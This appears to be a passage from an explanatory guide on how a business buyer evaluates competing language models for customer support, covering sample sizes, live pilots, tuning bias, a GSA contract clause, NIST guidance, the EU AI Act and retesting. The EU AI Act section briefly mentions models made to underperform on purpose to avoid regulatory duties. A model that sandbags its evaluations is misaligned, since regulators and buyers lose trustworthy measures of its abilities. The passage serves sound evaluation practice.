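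Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 bad replies from each model. Only about three in ten replies are bad, so staff would have to grade roughly 1,300 replies, more than the 1,000 in one complete run of both models. For a single purchase, the firm may do better to grade one run by hand instead of using an LLM judge. The judge saves labour mainly when the firm will reuse it on later models.

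### Trying the models on live work

Stored tickets can't show what happens after a model replies. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which did as well as their accuracy on expert-labelled data had led people to expect. A pilot on live tickets can measure whether customers write in again about the same problem, how much staff time each model saves and what reviewers have to correct.

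The firm should assign customers to A or B at random, and keep each customer with the same model so that it doesn't attribute one model's mistakes to the other. Staff can check every reply at first, and later only a sample.

A pilot can't use paired comparisons, because each ticket goes to only one model. To match the precision of running both models once on 500 stored tickets, it needs about 1,100 tickets per model. The support firm receives enough tickets in a day, though it has to wait longer to see which customers write in again. A firm with 1,000 tickets a month would need more than two months, so it should rely more on stored tickets.

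### Where a buyer's test can mislead

The firm's test will still be too small to rule out rare disasters, so the firm also needs limits on what the model can do.

Old tickets may also be a poor guide to new ones. If a simple chatbot already answers the easy questions, the tickets that reached staff are harder than average. A sample from January will contain many tickets about returned Christmas presents. Conversations are also difficult to test because a recorded customer can't answer a question the original employee never asked. If A asks for an order number and the log doesn't contain one, the test can't continue fairly. Staff can play the customer, but that is slow. A language model could do it instead, although the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial did not predict well how real people would do.

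Tuning can also distort the comparison. The firm will probably rewrite its instructions when a model does badly, and each rewrite gives the model another chance at a lucky score. Suppose the firm tries ten equally good sets of instructions on A, each once on the same 500 tickets, and their scores are as closely related as A's and B's were on the benchmark. The best set will look about 2 points better than it really is. If B got only one set, those 2 points are most of the 2.75-point lead A needs. The firm should tune both models the same amount, on a separate batch of tickets, and use the 500 only after the instructions are final.

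Every test also exposes the tickets to the vendors being tested, because the tickets pass through their servers. A buyer who plans to reuse the tickets should check that each vendor's contract forbids training on them.

Hardy and colleagues found that the cost of human grading discouraged thorough testing, and that developers usually did the manual testing of their own models. The support firm has a similar problem if the engineer who wrote A's instructions also grades A's replies.

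### A right to test in US government contracts

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, includes the buyer's right to test in its contract clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. The clause therefore applies until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking.

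According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature, such as a chatbot or an agent. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use standard click-through terms to remove the right to test.

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

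Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy several of the clause's terms:

- The government may run its own benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. A test of the bare model would miss the instructions, search tools and filters around it.
- Before replacing or withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give access to the old model and its successor side by side. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
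- The contractor must report a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its safeguards within seven days of identifying it. The notice has to describe the change, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found.
- For agents, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded steps, such as which sources the system retrieved, so far as the system records them.

These terms offer limited protection. "Reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a change, so the agency may have used the worse version for some time before the contractor tells it. Many contractors resell another company's model. If that company withdraws it, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. A private firm will usually have less bargaining power than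 GSA and may not get even these terms.

An evaluation period is also of little use to an unprepared buyer. Fifteen days is enough to run and grade 500 stored tickets, but hardly enough to also collect the tickets, agree on grading rules and check a judge. The support firm's most useful preparation is therefore the work it can do before any vendor announces a change.

The open-ended list of things the government may test for has drawn criticism. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she worries that an agency could use the phrase to reject models for content it dislikes. This is a benchmark validity problem with legal consequences, because a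 vendor can't dispute a test result if nobody has defined what the test measures. An agency can publicly define what it is testing for and still keep the questions secret, which would protect both the vendor and the test.

### Official guidance and official tests

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance for organisations that run such tests. The first draft of this guidance, NIST AI 800-2, appeared in January 2026, and NIST invited comments until March 31. It deals with automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The statistical report NIST AI 800-3, discussed earlier, goes into more detail on analysis and reporting.

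NIST announced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency names technical staff as the main audience but hopes the guidance will also inform purchasing. It considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they can't meet every objective. It also asked readers which practices in the draft were established and which were only emerging, so buyers shouldn't treat the draft as a settled standard.

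A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the support firm needs. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The assessment consists of "events" and tools that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until October 6. AI 800-2 helps a firm that has already decided to use an automated benchmark, while the August framework starts earlier, with what the firm wants to find out. With either document, the firm still has to supply its own figures, such as the $4 cost of a failed ticket.

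NIST also tests models itself. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Models can't have memorised answers that their developers never saw, but outsiders can't check the questions for faults, so they depend on NIST to audit its own test. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A genomics laboratory may find the results very useful, but the support firm will learn little from them about how well a model handles refunds.

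Buyers can't count on governments to publish everything they find, though there may be good security reasons to keep some results private. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told a body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes the order as part of a debate over who should assess such models.

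### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses benchmarks to help decide which developers have extra duties. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators should assess this with suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks. A model is also presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Below that level, the European Commission can still designate a model based on criteria that include benchmark results, model size, training data and number of users.

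The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the legal question is partly how the model ranks. A test that overstates every model's score could still show that ranking.

Unlike on a public leaderboard, a developer who wants to avoid the extra duties gains from a low score, so the regulator has to worry about models that underperform on purpose as well as models trained for the test. The computing threshold is a cruder measure of ability, but a developer can't avoid it by making a model answer badly. Buyers can't use the classification to judge quality, because it identifies models that need closer supervision, and some of those may be poor at customer service.

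### How long a result lasts

A test result describes a particular model, in particular software, on a particular kind of work. The decision drawn from it also depends on prices. These don't all change together, and some changes require much less new testing than others:

| What changes | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| The price of A or B | Recalculate the break-even gap, using the old results |
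| The firm's instructions or software | Run the stored tickets again |
| The model | Run the stored tickets again and repeat the checks for severe errors |
| The customers' questions | Draw and grade new tickets |

If A's extra price fell from $0.10 to $0.05, the break-even gap would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. A firm that had estimated the gap at 2 points from its test would have been right to buy B before the change and should consider switching to A after it, even without grading any new replies.

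Replacing a model has a much larger effect. Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. Customers had 61 days to test the new model.

A result has to stay useful long enough to repay the cost of the test. The 500-ticket test cost the support firm $2,500 and was worth about $2,330 a month, so it pays for itself after about five weeks of use. A firm with a tenth of the tickets would need about eleven months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to last about 14 months from the date in its name, so the smaller firm would have had to test it within about three months of that date. Later tests cost less because the firm can reuse its tickets and grading rules.

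Testing software can be discontinued too. OpenAI planned to close its Evals dashboard and API on the same day that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired. A buyer that keeps its tickets, expected answers and grading rules only in a vendor's product may have to rebuild the test during the weeks when it needs to run it. Keeping them in its own files lets the buyer move them to another tool.

Re-testing on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, catches gradual changes that nobody announces. Customers change how they write once they know a machine will answer, and a provider may alter a model without changing its name. If results vary as they did between A and B, a weekly check of 50 tickets would reliably separate a real change from chance only if performance had moved by well over 12 points. Re-running all 500 can reveal a change of 4 to 6 points, so the firm could use the weekly check to catch a breakdown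 and save the full test for the scheduled date or for when a vendor announces a change.
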